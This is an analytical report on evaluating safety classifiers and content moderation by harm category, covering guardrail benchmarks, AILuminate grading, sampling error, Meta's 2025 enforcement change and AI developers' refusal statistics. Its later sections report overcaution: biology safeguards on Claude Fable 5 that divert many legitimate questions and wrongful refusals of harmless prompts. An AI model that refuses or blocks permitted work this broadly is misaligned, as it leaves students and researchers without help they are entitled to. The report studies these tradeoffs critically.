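All the experiments with group DRO depend on someone's choice of groups, though the method can tolerate some mistakes in that choice. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA test without giving the algorithm the label for male. Instead, they gave it a related label, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as whether the person wore glasses. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% with average-loss training. But *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested many groupings on four datasets, including CivilComments, and found that some lowered the worst group's performance below what it was with no correction.

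The researchers also choose the goal. In most of these studies, they use worst-group accuracy both to select models and to evaluate them, so a method that raises it counts as an improvement. Koh and colleagues weigh misses and false alarms equally in their measure, but acknowledge that a real moderation system might not.

Which model is better can depend on the goal. On Waterbirds, early-stopped group DRO made more errors overall than full-length average-loss training but fewer in the worst group. If waterbirds on land were the worst group for both models, group DRO is better only when an error on one of those photos is at least 14.5 times as bad as an error on any other, which the experiment can't determine.

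## Tests of safety classifiers by harm category

Several teams have tested finished guardrail models category by category, though no published experiment seems to have trained a filter to improve performance on its worst harm category. Some of the tested models perform as unevenly across categories as Filter A. The tests also show that which model ranks first depends heavily on the score, the labels and the number of prompts in each category.

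### One benchmark with three winners

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tests 14 open guardrail models on 79,331 text samples, 54.7% of them unsafe. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali combined four public datasets and sorted the contents into eight categories. They left out weapons, terrorism and financial crime, which they class as security or privacy issues, so the benchmark doesn't cover Filter A's weakest category. A model gets credit for an unsafe sample if it labels the sample unsafe for any reason.

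The table shows recall for three of the models and the average of all 14. The false positive rates follow from the published recall and precision.

| | Average of 14 | Qwen Guard | Nemotron Safety | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.78 | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.994 |
| Violence | 0.71 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.892 | 0.708 | 0.807 |
| Sexual content | 0.59 | 0.891 | 0.830 | 0.665 |
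| Health misinformation | 0.57 | 0.822 | 0.738 | 0.856 |
| Harassment | 0.54 | 0.778 | 0.759 | 0.572 |
| Profanity | 0.51 | 0.763 | 0.850 | 0.431 |
| Threats | 0.43 | 0.726 | 0.612 | 0.676 |
| **Worst category** | | 0.726 | 0.612 | 0.431 |
| **Recall, all harm pooled** | | 0.840 | 0.773 | 0.709 |
| **F1** | | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.720 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.699 |
| **False positive rate** | | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

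Each of these three models is the best of the 14 by a defensible criterion. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety has the highest F1 and accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen Guard has the highest pooled recall and worst-category recall. MD-Judge has the highest recall for violence and self-harm, so a developer who cares most about physical injury might choose it even though it misses more than half of the profanity.

Qwen Guard's lead in recall comes with many more false alarms. It catches about 2,900 more unsafe items than Nemotron but wrongly flags about 5,300 more safe ones, or 1.8 extra false alarms for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile when more than half the items are unsafe. If the same error rates held in traffic where 2% of prompts are harmful, each extra catch would come with about 108 extra false alarms. Choosing between Filters A and B is simpler than choosing between these two real models because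 A and B raise equal numbers of false alarms.

MD-Judge leads Qwen Guard on self-harm by only three items, having caught 172 of the benchmark's 173 to Qwen Guard's 169. Even if MD-Judge caught everything Qwen Guard did plus three more, the difference could easily be chance. When two equally good models disagree on three items, one of them gets all three right a quarter of the time. A developer could reasonably treat the two as tied on self-harm and choose between them on other grounds.

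### The lowest recall is often for profanity

Seven of the 14 models, including MD-Judge, have their lowest recall on profanity. Four do worst on threats, two on violence and one on health misinformation. A developer trying to raise MD-Judge's worst-category recall would therefore start with profanity, which many products allow and which is probably the least harmful of the eight categories.

Two weaker models, EthicalEye and Google's ShieldGemma, miss different kinds of harm. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, catches 92% of profanity but only 19% of violence and 42% of self-harm. ShieldGemma catches 14% of profanity, 70% of violence and 96% of self-harm. EthicalEye has both the higher pooled recall (0.60 against 0.45) and the higher worst-category recall (0.19 against 0.14), even though it misses most of the violence and self-harm and raises about three times as many false alarms.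 Weighting the categories by severity would reverse this ranking if violence and self-harm were weighted heavily enough relative to profanity.

The averages over all 14 models also need careful interpretation, because some of the models had a much narrower purpose. PoliteGuard detects impoliteness, and MetaHateBERT detects hate speech and unsurprisingly catches only 4% of violence. Among the five models with the highest pooled recall, average recall is much higher but still uneven, at 96% for self-harm and 62% for threats.

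### Gaps between categories or gaps between datasets

Part of the gap between self-harm and threats may come from the data. All the self-harm items come from BeaverTails, which people labelled by hand. Most of the threats and profanity come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text scored by an automated toxicity classifier. Harsh and colleagues counted an item from it as unsafe if any of its seven scores was above 0.5. Items labelled this way make up 73% of the benchmark's unsafe items.

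MD-Judge catches 94% of the unsafe items from BeaverTails but only 62% from RealToxicityPrompts. It may be bad at recognizing threats, or the automated scoring may have labelled many harmless sentences as threats. If a tenth of the "threats" were harmless, a perfect filter would have a measured recall of only 0.90 on them. The scores also average the toxicity of a prompt and the text that follows it, but according to the study, the models were tested on prompts only, so some labels may depend on text the models were never given.

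When Harsh and colleagues raised the cut-off to 0.7, MD-Judge's pooled recall rose from 0.71 to 0.86 and Qwen Guard's from 0.84 to 0.92, so many of the misses were borderline items. Qwen Guard had the highest recall at every cut-off, but the classifier with the highest F1 changed. It was Qwen Guard at 0.3 and 0.4, Nemotron at 0.5, DynaGuard at 0.6 and Granite Guardian at 0.7. The F1 rankings are therefore unstable, although the paper concludes that the rankings are stable. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the unsafe share of the benchmark from 91% to 24%, which makes false alarms count for more in F1. Nemotron's first place depends on the 0.5 cut-off, which the team chose because it was the midpoint of the scale.

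Qwen Guard's rank also depends on how its third label, "controversial", is counted. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe. Counting it as safe would lower Qwen Guard's recall from 84% to 47% and move it from first place to tenth, but would raise its precision from 69% to 89% and cut its false positive rate from 46% to about 7%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard has a similar false positive rate of 7% and a recall of 25%. Harsh and colleagues call such models dangerously conservative because they miss so much, but some of the difference between models may come from where developers set the threshold, not from how well the models recognize harm.

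The benchmark cannot show which categories cause the false alarms. Every safe item comes from RealToxicityPrompts. The other three datasets supply most of the harmful questions about suicide and violence, but no harmless ones. The data therefore can't establish whether MD-Judge's 99% recall on violence comes from identifying harmful content correctly or from flagging anything that mentions violence.

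### Harmless prompts on the same subjects

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests safety classifiers against more than 1,000 rules taken from over 150 real safety policies in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and computer code. Language models wrote examples that broke each rule and matching examples on the same subject that complied with it, so the test measures false alarms as well as misses in each domain. The examples are synthetic, so they may not resemble what users actually write.

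The team tested 19 guardrails and reported results for 12 areas, counting the parts of some domains separately. Four guardrails had the best F1 in at least one area. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a guardrail, was best on all three kinds of social media. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian model was best on finance, law and education. A larger version was best on workplace rules and code, and MD-Judge 2 was best on cybersecurity. Almost all the guardrails did worse on code than on cybersecurity, although the two subjects are closely related. GPT-4o caught 90% of the violations in cybersecurity and 33% of those in code.

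A newer version of a classifier can be better on average but much worse in some categories. Between the second and fourth versions of Meta's LlamaGuard, recall rose from 36% to 55% on private messaging but fell from 60% to 3% on violations of European data-protection rules. A developer who upgraded because of better social-media results might not notice that the filter now missed almost all of these violations.

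A filter that hardly works can also rank well on worst-area recall. The smallest LlamaGuard 3 model caught between 44% and 53% of violations in each area, and its F1 scores imply that only about half of its flags were right. The test has roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so flagging at random would do about as well. Yet the model's worst-area recall of 44% was the fifth highest of the 19 filters and well above GPT-4o's 33%. By F1, GPT-4o was far better in 10 of the 12 areas and about equal in the other two. A filter that flags at random has similar recall in every category, which is another reason to compare worst-category recall only among filters with similar false positive rates.

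Choi and colleagues made that comparison for their tests in finance, medicine and law. They measured F1 at each model's usual threshold, and also how many harmful prompts each model catches when its threshold is set to flag only 1% or 5% of harmless ones. The table gives the results at those two limits, averaged over the three domains.

| | F1 at usual threshold | Recall with 1% false positives | Recall with 5% false positives |
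|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard2 | 75.5% | 22.7% | 35.3% |
| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | 70.5% | 46.0% | 75.6% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 86.2% | 91.3% |

Llama-Guard2 beats the permissive version of Aegis-Guard on F1 but catches half as many harmful prompts at either limit. At its usual threshold, Llama-Guard2 wrongly flags 25% of harmless prompts, while Aegis-Guard flags 1.3%. These false alarms lower F1 less than they would if harmful prompts were rarer, because about half of the test prompts are harmful. ExpGuard, the team's own model, leads throughout, but its training examples were made in the same way as the test, which probably helped.

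Using one fixed threshold can change which domain looks weakest. At its usual threshold, the original Llama-Guard misses 75% of harmful medical prompts and about 50% of those in finance and law, but it flags no harmless medical prompts. When each domain has its own threshold, set to allow 1% false positives, medicine becomes the model's best domain, with 45% recall compared with 30% in finance. At 5% false positives, recall is between 70% and 74% in all three. The model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well in medicine as in the other domains, and its poor result in medicine came from using the same threshold for all of them.

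### What a headline score leaves out

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the company Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, ranks models by their mean F1 on three public datasets. One has 5,083 prompts from real users, about 7% of them toxic. Another has 450 handwritten prompts chosen to expose filters that react to alarming words in harmless questions. The datasets count equally, so the largest doesn't dominate the average even though it has 70% of the prompts. But F1 depends on the base rate of harm, and the average combines one dataset where harm is rare with two where it is common.

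The comparison also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed through, and advises readers to choose according to which error does more damage to their product. For medical tools and child safety, according to the comparison, recall on the harms specific to the field matters more than overall F1. But it doesn't report recall by kind of harm, so a buyer who follows this advice has to run a separate test.

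Recall for one category can fall much further than the average score across categories. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that labels posts as safe or as a low, medium or high risk for hostility between men and women. It chooses the label by a vote among the labels of similar earlier posts. The team varied how evenly the labels were represented among 40,000 stored posts. With equal numbers, the average F1 across labels was 83.8% and the lowest recall for any label was 76.6%. When the most common label had eight times as many posts as the rarest, the average F1 was 69.3% and the lowest recall was 51.4%. The average fell by 14.5 points and the minimum by 25.2, so in this case the problem was easier to see in the minimum.

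In another experiment, the team changed the policy to exempt some kinds of post, such as factual discussion of one person, and updated the stored labels to match. Average recall fell only slightly, from 83.9% to 82.8%. The lowest recall, which was for low-risk posts both times, fell from 76.0% to 74.1%. Recall for high-risk posts fell from 90.1% to 83.8%, a drop that would be hard to detect from either score. High-risk, the most serious label, had started with the highest recall, so it could lose six points without becoming the lowest. Some of these errors may matter little, because a high-risk post that the system labels medium-risk counts as a miss even if moderators still remove it.

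In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven moderation systems could identify the right category of harm. One of the systems was their own, which the Singapore government uses. Scores for individual categories ranged from 30% to 70%, and no system was best in every category. These figures aren't comparable with those of Harsh and colleagues, who gave credit for any unsafe label. Most products can mislabel a threat as "hate" as long as they block it, but a product that forwards messages about self-harm to a crisis line needs the right category.

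A classifier's performance can vary even more by language than by harm category, and English results broken down by harm category would not show this. On one of the Singaporean tests, OpenAI's moderation classifier had an F1 of 64% for Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages, and 7% for Tamil. Tan and colleagues report 88% and 67% for their own system.

### How AILuminate grades twelve hazards

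AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests complete chat systems instead of separate classifiers and gives each an overall grade. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, defamation and unqualified advice. The paper *AILuminate* (2025) describes an official test of 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Several language models together classify each response as violating the rules or not, and the system's score is the percentage of responses that violate them.

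The grade depends mostly on how this percentage compares with that of a reference system:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The overall grade pools all the responses. Because every hazard has the same number of prompts, this pooled percentage equals the plain average of the 12 hazard percentages. With unequal numbers, the two measures can rank systems differently, as when Filter B beats Filter A on the plain average of category recalls but not on pooled recall. The number of prompts written for each hazard therefore determines its weight in the overall grade.

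A chatbot can do very badly on one of the 12 hazards and still have a good average, and the published rules set no minimum for any hazard. Suppose the reference system gives violating responses to 3% of the prompts for every hazard. A chatbot gives 90 violating responses to the 1,000 weapons prompts and 8 to the 1,000 prompts for each of the other 11 hazards. Its total is 178 out of 12,000, or 1.5%, just under half the reference rate, so it is graded "Very Good" overall despite being graded "Poor" on weapons.

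MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard, so anyone who checks those grades can see the "Poor". But the top-level grade is meant for nontechnical people deciding whether to buy or release a system, and they are perhaps the least likely to check the others. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns them not to rely on the benchmark alone.

The hazard grades don't measure severity either. They compare a chatbot's failure rate with a reference, which is the worse result, overall and for each hazard, from the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. If the reference gave bad advice on 10% of the advice prompts, a chatbot that did so on 5% would be "Very Good". If the reference failed on 0.4% of the weapons prompts, a chatbot that failed on 1.2% would be "Poor". The standard may be stricter for the graver hazard, but only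 because small open models already do well on it, and it is lax for any grave hazard on which they do badly.

The score also doesn't count false alarms. All the prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, so a chatbot that refused every request would be rated "Excellent". Instead of measuring false alarms, MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a system to refuse the tested topics selectively, and it can ban those who do.

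### Sampling error in the lowest score

Recall estimates are imprecise for categories with few test prompts. Filter B caught 17 of 20 weapons prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.95, so the filter may miss anywhere from about 5% to 36% of weapons prompts. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take around 200 weapons prompts, and narrowing it to two points would take more than 1,200.

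The lowest of several estimates also tends to be too low, because the category with the lowest score probably scored below its true recall by chance. Suppose a filter has a true recall of 0.85 in all 13 categories of a policy, and the test has 20 prompts per category. The lowest measured recall will be 0.71 on average, and in about 60% of such tests at least one category will score 0.70 or less. With 1,000 prompts per category, the lowest measured recall will be 0.83 on average.

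A filter tested on more categories, or with fewer prompts in each, will tend to have a lower worst-category recall than an equally good filter tested on fewer or larger ones. The category with the lowest recall may also change from one test to the next. A developer who retrains the filter to improve that category may see a gain that would have happened anyway, since a category that scored low partly by chance will usually score better on new prompts.

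Choosing between filters creates the opposite error. If a developer tests 14 filters and keeps the one with the highest worst-category recall, that score may be too high, because chance probably helped that filter more than most. Testing the chosen filter again on new prompts corrects for this. Similarly, for a weak category, the developer can write a new set of prompts and use only the new result. For a rare harm, this also takes much less work than enlarging every category.

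Even 1,000 prompts per category give imprecise estimates when violations are rare. If a chatbot breaks AILuminate's rules on 10 of the 1,000 prompts for a hazard, the interval for its true rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the reference system's rate is exactly 1%, the chatbot gets "Good" but might deserve "Fair". A chatbot with one violation in 1,000 gets "Excellent" for the hazard, though its true rate could be nearly 0.6%. These intervals don't account for mistakes by the models that judge the responses, which *AILuminate* describes as the largest source of error. MLCommons tuned these models to miss few violations, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. Because this bias also raises the reference system's measured rate, it has less effect on the grades.

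The usual formulas also assume that prompts are independent, but prompts for rare harms often aren't. Testers seldom have 1,000 real weapons requests, so they write new ones or vary a few old ones. AILuminate's suppliers could write prompts as variants of original "seeds", and the paper lists padding a test with near-identical prompts as one way benchmarks can fail. If a tester reworded 20 requests 50 times each to make 1,000 prompts, and the filter treated every version of a request alike, the test would be no more precise than one with 20 prompts.

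## Error rates in deployed moderation and refusal systems

Testers can measure recall because they know which of their prompts are harmful, but a company running a live system doesn't know which harmful items got through, so it has to estimate its misses from samples. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes some such estimates. They are especially useful because in January 2025 Meta changed how its systems balance misses against false alarms, and treated severe harms differently from lesser ones.

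### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta's automated systems used to search for a wide range of violations and removed many posts before anyone reported them. Meta still searches for illegal content and the most severe violations, such as child exploitation and terrorism, but it now relies more on users' reports for the rest. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes and worked on them, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

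Meta accepted that it would miss more of the less serious harms in exchange for fewer wrongful removals, and tried to maintain its protection against more serious harms. This is closer to weighting errors by severity than to maximizing average accuracy or worst-category recall. The weights also depend on the audience, since Meta still hides bullying from teenagers even if no one has reported it.

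In the United States, Meta's moderation mistakes fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The tradeoff was a rise in prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of content views that went to violating content. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more and has since become much higher. The table continues the series with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026.

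| Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to make fewer mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher again | The effort to make fewer mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
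| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

In mid-2026, a view on Facebook was about three times as likely to be of violent or graphic content as in late 2024. Meta acknowledges that its changes caused part of the rise in early 2025. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase largely to a change in how reviewers labeled the samples. If so, the earlier figures were probably too low, and the true increase is less than threefold. Prevalence then fell by about a fifth after Meta adjusted its automated detection, which suggests that detection settings also affect prevalence.

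### Fewer removals or more accurate ones

A company can make fewer mistakes by removing less. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organization, and Social Media Today both raise this objection, and Meta did remove much less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest number since 2018. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million. Engadget also noted that Meta hadn't explained how it calculated the 50% fall in mistakes it reported.

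Suppose Meta used to remove 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it now removes 500 at the same error rate, it makes 75 mistakes, already 50% fewer. To cut mistakes by 75%, it would also have to halve the share of removals that are wrong, from 15% to 7.5%.

Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that are correct, with its figures for the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the items the company has acted on, and that sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles any disagreement. In that first quarter, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. At the end of June 2026, it was about 91% and 92%. The estimate for December 2024 implied precision of 80% to 90%. Precision has therefore probably improved, but perhaps by only a point or two, and much of the early fall in mistakes may have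 come from removing less. The comparison is rough because the 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks and the newer measure covers most but not all enforcement actions.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many correct removals Meta gave up for each mistake it avoided. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that automated removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. If 10% of removals were wrong in both periods, Meta avoided 1.8 million mistakes and gave up 16 million correct removals, or about nine for each mistake avoided. If 20% of the earlier removals and 10% of the later ones were wrong, it avoided 5.3 million mistakes and gave up 12.5 million correct removals, or about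 two for each mistake avoided.

By the cost rule, missing that many more violations for each wrongful removal avoided makes sense only if wrongly removing a post is at least two to nine times as bad as missing a violation, which corresponds to a threshold between about 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold in that range may be reasonable for rude jokes but would be far too high for death threats. The true number of missed violations was probably lower, because Meta loosened some of its rules at the same time, so some of the posts it stopped removing were no longer violations.

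Better classifiers can reduce misses without this sacrifice. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to close gaps in its detection of nudity and sexual activity, and the prevalence of this content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Precision across all categories was no lower than in late 2025, but that doesn't show whether the nudity filter became more or less accurate. A single precision figure for each platform can hide poor performance in one category, just as pooled recall can.

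Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This is close to a false positive rate, since nearly all posts are harmless. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals. In the next quarter, a bug more than doubled false positives for a short time.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes people who lost whole Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and often could appeal only to another AI system. Meta's precision measure counts pieces of content, but losing years of photos and contacts is more harmful than losing one comment. A developer who set thresholds according to harm would require much stronger evidence to ban an account than to remove a comment.

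### What prevalence and the proactive rate leave out

Prevalence measures how much harmful content people see, which matters, but it doesn't measure a filter's recall or show which categories the filter handles worst. A filter that catches 80% of 1,000 violating posts leaves 200 up, and so does one that catches 90% of 2,000. Prevalence would be the same in both cases if the remaining posts got equal numbers of views, even though the second filter misses half as large a share. Prevalence can also rise when a filter hasn't changed, for example because a war produces more violent footage.

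The hateful-conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives prevalence, the number of items Meta acted on, the number users appealed, the number Meta restored, and the "proactive rate", but not recall. *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an independent dataset built from Meta's figures, covers about 16 policy areas but has Facebook prevalence figures for only five of them.

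Meta's proactive rate is the share of the items it acted on that its systems found before anyone reported them. It is easy to mistake for recall, but it leaves out everything that neither the systems nor the users found. Filter A catches 6 of 20 weapons prompts. If nobody reported the other 14, its proactive rate for weapons would be 100%. If users reported two of them, the rate would fall to 75%, even though more weapons prompts would have been found.

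This matters most for the gravest harms. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). That percentage is a share of the content Meta acted on, not of all such material on its platforms. People who exchange it in private have no reason to report each other, so the percentage would probably be high even if Meta missed a lot.

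Other figures suggest that Meta kept looking for this material after January 2025. Its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, rose from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.6 million in the fourth. The increase could reflect more abuse rather than better detection, so it doesn't prove that recall improved, but it is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from enforcement.

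Changes to the rules make comparisons over time even harder. In January 2025, Meta also relaxed its restrictions on what people may say about gender and sexual identity. Posts that broke only the old rules no longer count towards prevalence, even if they hurt the same people. SMEX argues that the figures before and after the change therefore can't be compared, which seems right for hateful conduct. It also argues that weaker detection hides violations from the prevalence figures, but this is less convincing because Meta estimates prevalence from labelled samples of content, not from what its filters catch.

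Meta chooses the samples and writes the rules for labelling them, so outsiders have to trust both. In March 2026 it said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. That is another reason to be cautious about the increase in violent content in 2026, although Meta attributes the increase to events.

### Abuse of members of Congress

Critics have tried to measure the effects of the change independently. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, collected nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change, and used language models to classify them. Ynetnews reports the counts and the total number of comments, which rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The rates in the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

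| | Comments before | Comments after | Per 100,000 before | Per 100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 314 | About 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

The CCDH emphasizes the counts, which show threats quadrupling and bullying more than doubling. As a share of all comments, threats rose by about two-thirds and bullying didn't rise. The rates are better evidence about moderation, because Meta had also started to recommend more political content, which brought politicians more comments of every kind. The counts matter more to the politicians, because getting more friendly comments doesn't make a threat less frightening. Each politician received an average of 18 threats in the first six months and 76 in the next.

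Even the rise in the rate of threats may have other causes. The period after the change coincided with the first months of a new presidency, and the study has no comparison group of politicians on a platform that kept its rules. Human checks found the classification about 79% accurate. If this means that a fifth of the flagged comments weren't abusive, the counts are too high in both periods, but the comparison between the periods could still be roughly right.

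Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). That can be true even if abuse rose sharply in comments on the pages of 100 politicians, because those comments are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. A prevalence figure for the whole platform is a pooled score, so a small group of targets can face much more abuse than the average.

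A similar study by the Anti-Defamation League found a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. The study analysed 337,763 comments from January 1 to April 7, 2025, according to the Jerusalem Post. Meta announced its change on January 7, so the study covers only six days before the announcement. The rise is worrying, but it can't establish much about how Meta performed before the change.

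The critics' predictions were partly wrong. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (March 2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence, but automated removals fell by about half, or 17.8 million. The critics were right to doubt that users would fill the gap, since user reports rose by only half a million.

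### How AI developers report errors by category

Developers of AI assistants publish less about live errors than Meta does. They mostly report pre-release tests in documents called system cards, which often score several harm categories separately. For example, in October 2025 OpenAI gave the following results for two versions of GPT-5, based on tests with harmful combinations of text and images. Each score is the share of responses that graders did not judge unsafe.

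| | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack planning | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Hate | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| Self-harm | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Extremism | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Erotic content | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| Illicit activity | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| **Average of the six** | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| **Worst category** | 0.982 | 0.986 |

The average and worst-category scores both improved, but the score for attack planning, perhaps the most dangerous of the six categories, fell slightly. A developer who weighted attack planning heavily might prefer the older version, though the drop could be due to chance. If the test had 200 attack-planning prompts, a score of 0.995 would mean one unsafe response.

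Like AILuminate's grades, these scores don't count wrongful refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol without refusing harmless ones more often. Meta couldn't achieve both by raising thresholds alone. A model can improve on both totals and still get worse in one category.

Anthropic also breaks down wrongful refusals by topic. *Section 8*, an independent summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.04% of harmless prompts about child safety, compared with 0.67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The new model refused 0.01% of harmless prompts about disordered eating. Both of the new model's rates are far below the 1.02% of harmless prompts that Filters A and B wrongly flag, but the test prompts may be easier than the ones that worried parents or patients write.

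### Stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity

Low refusal rates on ordinary sensitive subjects don't measure how often safeguards block legitimate scientific work. Developers add stricter safeguards in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity because missing a single harmful request there could do exceptional damage. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms for this reason. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

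When the safeguards flag a biology question, the older Opus 4.8 may answer it in place of Fable 5. This makes a false alarm less serious, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, and so justifies a lower threshold. If a miss is as bad as 99 refusals of harmless questions, the filter should refuse when the chance of harm exceeds 0.01. If a weaker answer is only a fifth as bad as a refusal, the filter should switch models when the chance exceeds 0.2 / 99.2, or about 0.002.

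Dangerous questions are so rare that almost everyone blocked at such thresholds is innocent. This could still be the right policy if missing a dangerous question could contribute to an epidemic, but it leaves students and researchers without answers to legitimate questions.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggers the switch to Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, a report by DeepLearning.AI, notes Anthropic's warning that the precautions are imperfect and could hinder performance when they shouldn't. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how often it occurs. To judge how serious the problem is, a developer would need the false positive rate on real questions from biologists, and some idea of how much time biologists lose or how much of their work fails because of the weaker answers.

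Anthropic has also reduced the burden on legitimate users by narrowing the categories it blocks. It gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5 but allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users, because attackers do this more often. This change helps programmers who check their own code more than defenders who have to examine software without the source.

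How strict safeguards should be also depends on what the model can do. Claude Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cybersecurity tasks than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If a model adds little to what an attacker could already do, a miss does less harm and a false alarm is harder to justify. The severity weight for a category therefore has to change as models improve.

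OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Pooling these scores with those for ordinary harmful prompts would hide both the earlier weakness and most of the gain. The company is also more conservative with accounts it judges to be higher risk. In principle this is efficient, because the same question is more likely to be harmful from an account with a record of suspicious requests. But if the risk assessment is wrong, one person can get many false alarms in a row, and an average over all users wouldn't show it.

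Trusted access lets a developer keep a strict threshold for the public while experts whose identity it has verified continue working. It has a similar drawback, because large companies and well-known laboratories can probably get access most easily, while students and independent researchers may have to use the restricted version even if their work is harmless.

### Self-harm and the lawsuits against OpenAI

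Self-harm conversations are harder to judge than single prompts because the danger may become clear only after many messages. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, Mythos Preview responded appropriately to 94% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. This was the largest improvement in any of the 10 risk categories. *Section 8* attributes the gain to updated graders that check, among other things, whether the model refers people to crisis services, so it isn't clear how much the model itself improved.

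Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like earlier models overall and rarely refused harmless requests, but responded less well than those models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. An overall score would have hidden this setback. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem on claude.ai, its own site, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions there also improved the responses of the later Mythos 5.1. A company that builds its own product on these models without similar instructions may get worse results than claude.ai does.

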